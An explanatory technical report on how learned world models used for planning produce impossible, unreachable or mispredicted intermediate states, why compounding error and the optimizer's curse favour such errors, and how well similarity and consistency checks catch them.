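# Hallucinated intermediate states in planning with learned world models, and whether similarity checks catch them

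## What is a hallucinated intermediate state in a plan?

A world model is a learned function that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. A robot or other agent can plan by running candidate action sequences through the model instead of trying them in the environment, then carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome. The plan passes through intermediate states between its start and its goal. An intermediate state is hallucinated if the environment can never be in it, if the agent cannot reach it from its current situation, or if the planned actions do not lead there. Similarity checks compare predicted states with real ones, but they may miss hallucinated states that closely resemble real ones.

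### How a planner uses a world model

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model for planning from camera images, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, LeWM. *DWM* (2026), a later paper on this family of models, reports that six further variants share the same basic components.

An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. DINO-WM borrows its encoder from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, which divides the image into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. That makes about 75,000 numbers per image. LeWM learns its own encoder and makes do with a single vector. A predictor then takes a latent state and an action and outputs the latent state that should follow. With z for the encoding of a real image, ẑ for a prediction and a for an action:

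ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

Training uses recorded sequences of images and actions, and reduces the squared difference between the predictor's output and the encoding of the next recorded image. Neither model has to generate the future image. Both papers add a decoder only so that people can view the latent states as images.

To judge a plan, the planner chains these predictions into a rollout. It encodes the current image, predicts the state after the first action, feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and continues to the end of the plan. Only the starting state comes from a real image. LeWM predicts one state for every block of five actions and plans five blocks ahead, so a plan covers 25 actions and contains five predicted states, four of them intermediate.

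The user supplies the goal as an image too. The planner encodes it as z_g and computes a cost, the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here H is the last step of the rollout. The intermediate states do not appear in this formula. They affect the cost only through the final state they lead to, so the cost does not penalize a plan for passing through a state that could not exist.

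What remains is to find actions with a low cost. The usual tool is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which searches by repeated sampling. With the settings that Maes and colleagues give, it works as follows:

1. Start from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over action sequences, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw 300 action sequences from it.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its cost.
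4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites.
5. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites.
6. Repeat from step 2, up to 30 times, and return the final mean as the plan.

A full search of 30 rounds generates 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predicted states for one plan, without using the real environment. Maes and colleagues point out that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost function has several local minima.

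Most systems add replanning, also called model predictive control (MPC). The agent executes part of the plan, observes the real outcome, encodes it and plans again. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which applies the same method to real robot arms, the arm executes only the first action before replanning, while LeWM's agent executes all 25. Zhou and colleagues found that replanning raised DINO-WM's success rate from 80% to 98% in a maze task and from 86% to 90% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. If the agent replans after every action, it may never act on a wrong predicted state late in the plan, but that state can already have influenced the choice of the first action.

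### Predicting every step or proposing subgoals

The planners above predict every state along the way, or at least every fifth. Others propose only distant states as subgoals, which a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) then tries to reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) groups the two designs together because in both, a model generates "targets", meaning states or sets of states, that the agent uses to decide what to do.

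The subgoal planners that Zhao and colleagues study include Skipper and LEAP. Skipper generates a handful of candidate states and builds a graph whose points are those states and the current state. It estimates the reward and discount for travelling between each pair of points, then computes the best route. LEAP uses CEM, as DINO-WM does, but samples sequences of subgoals instead of actions. Zhao and colleagues consider LEAP more fragile than Skipper because one hallucinated subgoal can spoil the whole sequence.

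People sometimes choose the subgoals instead of having a model generate them. For its pick-and-place tasks, *V-JEPA 2* gives the planner two images besides the final goal, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner works towards the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. The model has to predict only the states between these waypoints.

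### Feasibility as a probability

Whether an agent can reach a target depends on where it starts, how it behaves and how long it has. Zhao and colleagues put all three into their definition. Let D_π(s, g) be the number of steps that an agent takes to reach target g for the first time, if it starts in state s and follows policy π. This number can vary from one attempt to the next, since the policy or the environment may involve chance. The feasibility of the target within τ steps is then

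p(D_π(s, g) ≤ τ) = p(D_π(s, g) = 1) + … + p(D_π(s, g) = τ)

They call a target τ-feasible if this probability is above zero and τ-infeasible otherwise. Setting τ to infinity removes the deadline.

Even with the same start and target, feasibility depends on the policy and the deadline. Suppose the agent stands in the middle of a large empty grid, can step in four directions, and has the square to its right as its target. A policy that always steps right has a feasibility of 1 with a deadline of one step, while a policy that picks a direction at random has a feasibility of 1/4. With a deadline of three steps, the random policy's feasibility rises to 21/64, or about 0.33, because five of the 64 possible three-step walks first reach the target on the last step. A policy that always steps left has a feasibility of zero whatever the deadline.

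### Impossible and unreachable states

Most test environments do not provide the information researchers need to tell whether a target is feasible. Zhao and colleagues therefore built SwordShieldMonster, a grid world small enough for a computer to list every state and work out exactly which states lead to which. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the fullest account of its rules.

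The agent sees the whole grid from above and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Randomly placed lava covers some squares, and stepping on it ends the episode. The grid also contains a sword, a shield and a monster that guards a treasure. The agent picks up an item by moving onto its square and can never put it down. It earns the game's only reward by reaching the monster with both items. If it reaches the monster without both, the episode ends with no reward. Every grid has a safe path to the sword, the shield and the monster.

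Because the agent cannot drop anything, the states fall into four classes. Zhao and colleagues write them as pairs, sword first: ⟨0,0⟩ for neither item, ⟨1,0⟩ for the sword only, ⟨0,1⟩ for the shield only and ⟨1,1⟩ for both. The only possible changes of class are from ⟨0,0⟩ to ⟨1,0⟩ or ⟨0,1⟩, and from either of those to ⟨1,1⟩.

Zhao and colleagues give each generated state one of three labels. G.0 is for states that some policy can reach from the current state, given unlimited time. The other two are for hallucinated states.

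G.1 refers to impossible states, which have zero probability of being reached from any starting state under any policy. Some are obviously impossible, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others look normal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is on a square surrounded by lava. Each part of that image is an ordinary part of the game, but the agent could have reached the square only by crossing lava, which would have ended the episode.

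G.2 stands for unreachable states, which exist in the environment but can't be reached from the agent's current state. Once the agent has picked up the sword, it can never again be in a state where the sword lies on the floor. A predicted image of the agent holding the shield, with the sword still on its square, may be correct in every detail. An agent that took the shield first could have reached that state, but an agent that already holds the sword can't. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that already holds both items and plans its way to the monster through a state in which it holds neither. The starting position can also make states unreachable, since an agent that begins an episode with the sword can't reach any state without it.

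They call G.2 states "temporarily" infeasible, meaning that the same state would be feasible from a different starting point. In this game, a G.2 state stays unreachable for the rest of the episode. Such states can exist only in environments with moves that the agent cannot undo. Zhao's thesis describes a companion grid world, RandDistShift, that has the lava but no items to collect. There the agent can get from any state in which the game is still running to any other such state, so there are no G.2 states.

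### Mispredicted states

The two labels for hallucinations miss a third kind of error. Suppose the agent stands two squares below the shield with nothing in its hands, and the plan is to step up once. The model predicts that the agent will then hold the shield. That state is real, and the agent could reach it in two moves, so Zhao and colleagues' scheme labels it G.0, not a hallucination, even though one step up does not produce it. This report adds a category to their scheme, the mispredicted state, for a real and reachable state that the planned actions do not produce. Their feasibility measure comes close to capturing this category when τ is 1, the deadline they use to screen single predicted next states. But the G labels have no deadline and do not depend on the plan's actions.

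The addition matters because the clearest failures of image-based planners are of this kind. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM on the published DINO-WM and compared the model's predictions with a simulator. In their main task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door in a wall to reach a goal in the other room. In one example, the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall. The goal is a real state that the agent could reach through the door, but the planned actions don't take it there. In a second example, with LeWM, a robot arm drops a cube far from where the model predicts it will land.

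Both examples compare the predicted and actual states at the end of a plan. In a rollout, the model predicts each state from the one before. The predicted path begins in one room and ends in the other, so at some step the model must have predicted that the agent crossed over when the real agent stayed behind. That step may be the last one or an earlier one, and the final state alone does not show which.

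For a state ŝ that the model predicts after t planned actions from the current state s, the three kinds exclude one another:

| Kind | Condition | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible (G.1) | The environment can never be in ŝ | ŝ |
| Unreachable (G.2) | ŝ is real, but p(D_π(s, ŝ) < ∞) = 0 for every policy π | ŝ and s |
| Mispredicted | Some policy can reach ŝ from s, but the actions a₁, …, aₜ do not | ŝ, s and the planned actions |

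Whether a state is impossible depends only on the state and the rules of the environment. An unreachable state can become reachable if the agent starts somewhere else, and a mispredicted state can become a correct prediction if a single action in the plan changes. All three faults can occur in a planner that predicts every step, because it ties each state to particular actions. A planner that proposes subgoals without actions can produce impossible or unreachable states, but not mispredicted ones, because there is no action sequence yet to misrepresent.

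### Similarity checks, false acceptance and AUROC

A similarity check accepts a predicted state if it lies close enough to some reference, such as the nearest state in the training data. In latent space, it is hard to avoid having to choose what counts as close. A program can test whether two grid-world states are identical, but a predicted latent vector will almost never exactly match the encoding of a real image, so even checking whether an agent has reached a target requires a tolerance. When Zhao and colleagues adapted their method for detecting infeasible targets to Dreamer, an agent that learns from latent rollouts, they had to define "reached" by a distance between latent states.

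A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong state or plan. Users can reduce false acceptances by setting a stricter threshold, but the check will then also reject more correct states.

To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspect than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means that the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but reversed, so it tends to rate successful plans as more suspect.

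## How do wrong states get into the middle of a plan?

LeWM's predictor trains on single steps from real images, but in a rollout every step after the first starts from a prediction. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as one reason a model that predicts well over short distances can plan badly.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Let E(t) be the distance between the predicted state ẑₜ and zₜ, the encoding of the state that the same actions would really produce. The rollout starts from a real image, so E(0) = 0. The error one step later has two parts:

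ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁ = [pred(ẑₜ, aₜ) − pred(zₜ, aₜ)] + [pred(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁]

The bracket on the right is new error, which the predictor makes even when its input is correct. Assume that it never exceeds η. The bracket on the left is old error that has passed through the predictor. Assume that the predictor never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant. The old error then contributes at most L·E(t), which gives

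E(t+1) ≤ L·E(t) + η

Applying this n times from E(0) = 0 gives

E(n) ≤ η(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For any L other than 1, the right-hand side equals η(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound of this kind for models that predict probability distributions, to explain what researchers already called compounding error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes how the bound behaves for different values of L. Below 1 it levels off, at 1 it grows in a straight line, and above 1 it grows geometrically. With η = 0.01:

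| L | Bound after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 0.26 | 11.8 |

In the last row, the bound after 30 steps is almost 1,200 times the error of a single step. Each step here is one prediction, which can cover several actions. LeWM covers 25 actions in five predictions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound, but each prediction spans five actions and may have a larger L and η.

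L is likely to be large wherever a small difference in position changes what happens next. In the Wall task from the previous section, an agent level with the edge of the door can go through, but one a little to the side runs into the wall. If the predicted position is off by that much, the next few predictions can put the agent in the wrong room.

These figures are upper bounds, and the real error may be far smaller. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses the same kind of recursion and notes that the recursion ignores errors that cancel out. The bound also requires the one-step error to stay within η wherever the planner relies on it. In *ATLAS* (2026), the recursion covers all the candidate plans that a planner compares, so this limit has to hold for every plan. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics instead of the predictor's.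 That version needs the limit to hold at the states the rollouts visit, including predicted states that are already wrong. A low average error on recorded data does not guarantee that the limit holds in either case.

The size of the error also doesn't determine what kind of wrong state results. A prediction that has drifted by 0.26 may match the encoding of a different real state, in which case it is mispredicted or unreachable. It may instead fall where no real image would be encoded, in which case it is impossible.

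*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) measured how much wrong intermediate states lowered one planner's success rate. The planner, Agima, is a single model that proposes a move, generates an image of the result and takes that image as input before proposing the next move. In the main comparison, it observed the real environment only once every five moves. The researchers then replaced its imagined images with true images of what its proposed moves would produce, and left everything else unchanged. The table also gives Agima's success rate when it executed one move at a time and observed each real result.

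| What Agima saw between moves | Pacman | Maze2D | PushT | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own imagined images | 37% | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| True images of the proposed moves | 81% | 69% | 47% | 43% |
| The real result of each executed move | 84% | 62% | 42% | 47% |

With true images, Agima's success rate in the first three tasks was close to or above its rate with feedback after every move. Wrong images therefore explain most of the drop caused by planning five moves at a time. In Pacman, though, the true images also showed where the ghost had gone, which may be hard to predict from the agent's own moves. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, true images raised success by only three points, so wrong images were not the main obstacle there.

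Agima's plans are more vulnerable to a wrong state than CEM's in one respect. Agima chooses each action based on the latest image, so a wrong image can change every action that follows. CEM draws a whole action sequence before the model predicts anything, so a wrong state can only change the sequence's score.

### One bad subgoal in a chain

Subgoal planners can fail without any build-up of small errors, because a generator may propose an impossible or unreachable state outright. Zhao and colleagues show how this corrupts the planner's estimate of what a subgoal is worth. The correct estimate is

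value of a subgoal = reward on the way + discount × value of the state where the attempt ends

When the agent tries to reach a subgoal, the attempt ends at the subgoal if the agent can reach it, and otherwise ends wherever the agent is when time runs out. A planner that treats every subgoal as reachable uses the subgoal's value in both cases, so it can count the value of a state the agent will never be in. In a chain of subgoals, it also evaluates the next subgoal as if the agent were starting from that state.

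Suppose that 8% of a generator's proposals are bad and that the planner strings five together. If the proposals are independent, all five are good with probability 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The chain contains at least one bad subgoal with probability

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

For a chain of ten, the figure is 57%.

Proposals from one generator are unlikely to be independent. A generator that doesn't account for the sword the agent already holds may get several subgoals in the same chain wrong for the same reason. Without independence, if 8% of subgoals are bad, the probability that a chain contains at least one can be anywhere from 8%, if bad subgoals always occur together, to 40%, if no chain has more than one.

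This range applies only to chains picked at random, but a planner picks the chain with the best score. Out of 100 chains, about 34 would contain a bad subgoal. If the model overrates even one of these 34 chains enough to beat the 66 good ones, the planner will choose a bad chain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it may get worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model.

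### Learning from states that do not exist

A wrong state can also do lasting damage without ever being part of a plan that the agent carries out. In Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent uses its model to generate extra practice. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the future reward. After an action leads to state s′ and reward r, the agent moves Q(s, a) towards

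r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ is a discount factor and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent makes this update after each real step, then makes more updates in which the model supplies r and s′. Zhao and colleagues call this background planning.

The problem starts when the model predicts an s′ that does not exist. The agent can never visit that state, so real experience never directly corrects its value, which depends instead on how the programmer initialized the estimates and how the learning method generalizes from other states. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning. The hypothesis first appeared in a 2020 preprint under a different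 title. The paper also applies it to real states that the agent rarely visits, since their values may be almost as arbitrary.

BorderWorld, built to test the hypothesis, is a 42 × 42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. The agent's model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border, and every initial value was set to 1. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. With a discount of 0.95, chosen here for illustration, the route to a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. A predicted step into the border earns no reward but leads to a state with an initial value of 1, so it is worth 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and an agent acting on these values will try to enter the border instead of heading for the goal.

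Aminmansour and colleagues compared versions of Dyna that differ in which states they update. Three update the values of real states towards those of simulated states. Two others use a backward model, which predicts what state might have come before a real one, and update the value of that simulated state towards the value of the real one. A model error then affects mainly the simulated state's value. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, the first three versions improved a little and then stalled, with high values spreading inwards from the border. The two that learn only from the values of real states collected far more reward.

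The researchers deliberately put the flaw in BorderWorld's model, so the experiment shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning, but not how often they do. They also trained ordinary neural-network models for three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent with no model, but in Cartpole two of the three did better. One of the two supposedly safe versions also did worse than the model-free agent in Puddleworld, perhaps because it passes reward information back only one step at a time. Hallucinated values therefore don't fully explain which versions did well.

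Replanning discards a wrong predicted state when the next real observation arrives, but in Dyna, an update made from that state stays in the agent's value estimates. If the hallucinated value is too high, the agent may go where the model is wrong and collect data that corrects it, but if the value is too low, the agent avoids the area and never collects that data. When Aminmansour and colleagues let the models keep learning from new data, some of the vulnerable versions improved, but they generally did no better than the model-free agent.

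### When the planner leaves the training data

*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) describes a planner for which η was neither small nor fixed, although the recursion treats it as both. A simulated robot pushes 5 cm boxes around a table, and the model receives the boxes' exact positions and velocities instead of images. The paper compares a "dense" network, which predicts the new positions of all the boxes at once, with a "sparse" one, which first predicts which boxes will move and copies the others unchanged.

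For the planning test, the robot had to push one of three boxes to within 5 cm of a goal. CEM drew 256 action sequences in each of three rounds, looked 15 steps ahead and replanned after every step. CEM solved every episode when it planned with the true simulator, typically in about 11 steps, but solved none with either learned model. Random actions solved 15%.

Thakkar and colleagues traced the failure to the states on which the planner queried the models. The training data came from a scripted controller that pushed boxes purposefully, whereas CEM tries movements from many positions, often far from any box. On those states, the dense model predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 cm with nothing touching them, and the sparse model wrongly predicted no movement at all. The researchers had also kept only recorded steps in which something moved, which may have biased the dense model toward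 predicting movement everywhere.

A box that has slid 5 cm to the left is a physically possible state, since the robot could push it there. It is mispredicted because the planned actions wouldn't move the box that way. An error of 5 to 10 cm is at least as large as the whole margin for success. The planner's cost function made the problem worse because, unlike DINO-WM's, it includes the box's distance from the goal at every step of the rollout, so imaginary movement towards the goal improves a plan's score as soon as it appears.

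Thakkar and colleagues then retrained both models on a mix of scripted and random movement. They also gave the sparse model new input features that describe contact but not velocity. The planner stayed the same.

| What the planner used | Success before retraining | Success after | Final distance from goal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 100% | not retrained | 0.1 cm |
| Sparse model | 0% | 23% ± 6 | 20.4 cm |
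| Dense model | 0% | 0% | 31.8 cm |
| No model (random actions) | 15% | not retrained | 28.1 cm |

The sparse model's three training runs scored 25%, 15% and 30% over 20 episodes each, and Thakkar and colleagues conclude that it is not significantly better than random. They changed its inputs and its data together, so it is unclear which change helped. The dense model failed in all three runs and left the box farther from the goal than random actions did. Replanning after every step did not help, because the model was wrong about the first action each time.

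The study also suggests how loose the recursion's bound can be. With eight boxes, the dense model's average error was 0.33 after one step and 1.17 after 20, in a unit that combines metres and radians. Even with L = 1, the recursion would give a bound of 20 × 0.33 = 6.6. The comparison is rough because the one-step test included only steps with movement, but the actual error was far below the bound. The predictions were still useless, since assuming that no box ever moved gave an error of only 0.11 after 20 steps.

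### False claims in a language model's context

A planner built on a language model can carry a wrong state forward as text. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a door and writes down that the door is now open. If the door is still closed and the agent doesn't check, the false sentence stays in its context, the text that the model reads before each new step. The agent then plans to walk into the next room, and it may keep relying on the sentence even after that fails.

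To measure such errors, Song and Cai used four benchmarks in which a program knows the true state. Each environment is a network of items, such as subtasks or tool calls, and each item is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. At every step, the agent chooses an action and predicts the resulting statuses. The hallucinated-state rate is the share of predicted statuses that turn out to be wrong. Song and Cai also record the error rate at each step k, where an error pₖ is the probability of a wrong predicted state or an invalid action. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in H steps would be

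1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_H)

This is the subgoal calculation with a different rate at each step. Song and Cai use it only as a reference point, because a false claim can cause further errors.

Their remedy, Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network trained on true state changes. The network predicts what each promising or risky action would do, and the language model sees those predictions before it chooses. A consistency gate then compares the two forecasts. If A is the set of items that the language model expects to change and B is the set that the network expects to change, the gate computes their Jaccard similarity:

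C = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If neither the language model nor the network expects a change, C is 1. When C is high, the agent keeps its action. A middling value raises the action's estimated risk, and a low value sends the disagreement back to the language model for revision. Suppose the language model predicts that items 3 and 7 will be completed, while the network expects only item 3 to change. The predictions share one item out of two, so C = 0.5. In Song and Cai's example of this disagreement, item 7 still depends on unfinished work, and the gate triggers a revision.

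The formula compares which items change, but not what they change to. If the language model predicts that item 3 will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, C is still 1. The gate also accepts any mistake that appears in both predictions, because it compares them without access to the real outcome.

Song and Cai prove that a correction step of this sort lowers the probability of a wrong state from p to p(1 − αβ), where α is the chance of detecting an error and β is the chance of fixing a detected one. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.8, the correction would remove 56% of errors. The proof assumes that the gate never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and it covers a single step with a fixed action, not a whole plan.

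In most of the experiments, Song and Cai replaced the language model with a statistical simulation of its behaviour, calibrated on five real episodes with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the simulation, an agent that replanned without the network made errors on 24% of first steps and 39% of tenth steps. Over ten steps, it averaged 3.1 errors, compared with 1.3 for Hybrid-WM. If errors are assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one is 98% for that agent and 75% for Hybrid-WM. The rising error rate is consistent with false claims spreading, but these figures don't show that any later error came from an earlier false claim. The researchers also set the rates from which the simulation draws its errors.

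An ablation that removed one component at a time suggests that the correction gate reduced hallucinated states less than the network's forecasts did. The agent's hallucinated-state rate was 20.5% without the network, 10.8% without the gate, and 7.9% with both. Adding the gate also raised success from 77.2% to 83.8%.

Song and Cai also ran GPT-4o-mini itself on the four benchmarks and on a separate task that involves following links in a knowledge graph.

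| Test | Success, agent alone | Success, Hybrid-WM | Wrong statuses, agent alone | Wrong statuses, Hybrid-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent, four benchmarks | 66.8% | 83.8% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four benchmarks | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, knowledge graph | 83.3% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The real model completed every task on the four benchmarks even though it got more than one in six statuses wrong. On the knowledge graph, it succeeded five times out of six even though most of its predicted states were false. One likely reason is that Song and Cai's prompts give the agent the true current state before each action, so it doesn't have to rely on its earlier predictions. The agent in the door example isn't given the true state, and these experiments don't measure how far a false claim would spread if nobody corrected it.

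## Why does more search favour wrong predictions?

CEM keeps the action sequences with the lowest predicted costs. A sequence may have a low predicted cost because it works or because the model is wrong about it, and the cost alone does not show which. As the planner tries more sequences, at least one is more likely to have a very low predicted cost but a bad outcome.

### The optimizer's curse

Write the predicted cost of an action sequence a as

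c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

Here c_real(a) is the real-outcome cost, the same measure of distance to the goal but computed from the image that the actions actually produce. The model's error is ε(a). If ε(a) is negative, the predicted cost is lower than the real-outcome cost, so the plan looks better than it is.

Even if errors in predicted cost average zero across candidates, the chosen candidate's error tends to be negative, because the planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost and a negative error lowers that prediction. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces it to 1984 work by Harrison and March.

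The size of the effect is easiest to calculate if all N candidates have the same real cost and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The winner is then the candidate with the most negative error. On average, its real cost exceeds its predicted cost by about

σ√(2 log N)

where log is the natural logarithm. For the 9,000 candidates of a full CEM search, this comes to √(2 × 9.1) ≈ 4.3, so the winner would look about 4.3σ better than it is. The formula is an approximation for large N and runs a little high, since the exact average for 9,000 candidates is about 3.8σ. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the same expression is an upper bound even when the candidates differ in real quality, provided that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian.

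Suppose that one plan works and has a real cost of 0.2, while all the others fail and have a real cost of 1. If σ, the standard deviation of the prediction errors, is 0.25, the most overrated of ten failing plans has a predicted cost of about 0.6 on average, so the planner usually chooses the working plan. Among 9,000 failing plans, the most overrated has a predicted cost of about 0.05 on average, and the planner usually chooses a failing plan. If σ were 0.1, the most overrated of the 9,000 would have a predicted cost of about 0.6, and the larger search would do little harm. The outcome depends on how large the errors are compared with the gap in real cost between good and bad plans.

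Only errors that differ between candidates matter. Let a* be the candidate with the lowest real cost and â the one that the planner picks. Since c(â) ≤ c(a*),

c_real(â) − c_real(a*) ≤ ε(a*) − ε(â)

An error that all candidates share cancels on the right-hand side, and this shared error can be most of the total. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated kitchen, the candidates for a typical task shared 64% of the squared prediction error.

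The formula assumes a list of candidates fixed independently of the errors, but CEM draws each round around the previous round's elites, so if the model overrates some region, later rounds concentrate there. Similar action sequences also tend to have similar errors, and Jia and colleagues point out that errors grow with distance from the training data. The 4.3σ figure therefore illustrates the effect but does not predict its size in a real planner.

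Researchers had observed this problem in learned models well before the current image-based planners. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compared planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a network's input to produce a desired output. They used a learned model to optimize the valve settings of a simulated chemical reactor. The model's predictions differed greatly from the simulator's results, and the plan broke the reactor's pressure limit. They argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to choose plans that the model predicts wrongly. On a simulated running robot, a gradient-based optimizer failed completely until they added a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories. The same penalty raised CEM's average return from about 11,000 to 13,000, although results varied widely between runs.

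### Telling a search failure from a scoring failure

A failed plan does not prove that the model made a wrong prediction. The planner may have tried a good plan and ranked a bad one above it, or it may never have tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues built tasks with known solutions to tell these cases apart.

For PushT, the researchers took a 30-step stretch of a recorded demonstration, which they call a window, and replayed its actions in the simulator. They used the final image as the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. CEM then planned for the same goal without seeing those actions. Whenever its plan failed, the researchers compared the predicted cost of the known solution with the predicted costs of CEM's candidates. If the known solution's cost was lower than every candidate's, they counted a search failure, because CEM would have chosen that solution if it had sampled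 it. If any candidate's cost was equal or lower, they counted a scoring failure.

They applied this test in four simulated environments. In Wall, the known solution was a scripted path through the door. Metaworld is a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons, and RoboCasa is the kitchen. Besides DINO-WM, they used JEPA-WM, which has DINO-WM's image encoder but a different predictor, and the robot-arm model from V-JEPA 2.

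| Environment | World model | Tasks | CEM's failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

In most failures on PushT and Wall, the cost ranked a good plan first but CEM never sampled it, so these failures were not hallucinations in the relevant sense. In one PushT failure, the researchers decoded the predicted final states into images. The images showed that the model had correctly predicted both that CEM's plan would fail and that the known solution would succeed, so a check for wrong final states would have had nothing to reject.

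Better ranking would not have prevented many of these failures either. On a separate set of 64 PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates that CEM had considered for each task. Only 3 of CEM's 20 failures had a successful plan among those 900. Giving CEM better starting points did help. The researchers kept the model and cost function the same but replaced 100 of the 300 samples in CEM's first round with windows from similar demonstrations, a method called a warm start. DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 80 of the 96 PushT tasks and from 39 to 59 of the 64 Wall tasks.

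Even in a search failure, the model's other predictions may be wrong. The test also doesn't check intermediate states, which the cost ignores. In the six scoring failures on Wall, the path through the door had a predicted cost 3 to 5 times that of CEM's best candidate. This would fit the false wall crossing that Tian and colleagues observed in the same task.

### Overrated plans on Metaworld and RoboCasa

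Metaworld's standard test sets a goal 100 steps ahead, but CEM's plans there cover only 30 steps. Jia and colleagues again used 30-step windows so that a plan could reach the goal. They counted a task as solved if both the object and the robot's hand ended within 5 cm of their goal positions. In every failure, the model gave at least one of CEM's candidates a cost no higher than the known solution's.

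In one task, the arm had to open a door. The decoded prediction for CEM's chosen plan wrongly showed the door open, but in the simulator the door stopped about halfway. The plan's predicted cost was 0.79, lower than the 1.00 predicted for the known solution, which did open the door. The plan's real-outcome cost was 1.67.

Jia and colleagues executed several DINO-WM plans per task and scored each one twice, once on the predicted final state and once on the real one. The cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on real states but 0.54, close to chance, on predicted states, so the cost function itself was not the main problem. When they compared a successful plan with a failed one for the same task, the successful plan had the lower cost in 98% of pairs on real states and in 25% on predicted states. The 25% is below chance because CEM had selected the plans for their low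 predicted costs, and many of them failed.

The size of the error also depended on how each plan was chosen. A positive number in this table means the plan turned out worse than the model predicted.

| Plan (Metaworld, DINO-WM) | Median real cost minus predicted cost |
|---|---|
| The known solution | −0.58 |
| The demonstration window that best matches the task | −0.23 |
| The cheapest of 100 demonstration windows | −0.14 |
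| The cheapest candidate in CEM's last round | +0.29 |

The errors did not average zero, although the simple formula assumes they do. The model underrated plans taken from demonstrations, including the one that worked, and overrated the plans that CEM found. Overrating increased with selection, as the optimizer's curse would suggest, but CEM's candidates were also farther from the demonstrations, so the table cannot separate the two causes.

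RoboCasa gave a similar result with models trained on real robot data. On development tasks, the cost computed from real outcomes ranked successful plans ahead of failed ones 89% of the time with DINO-WM and 97% with V-JEPA 2. These rates fell to 55% and 38% when the cost used predicted outcomes. However, the tasks were easy, because standing still solved 69 of the 90. They therefore mainly tested whether the hand reached the right place.

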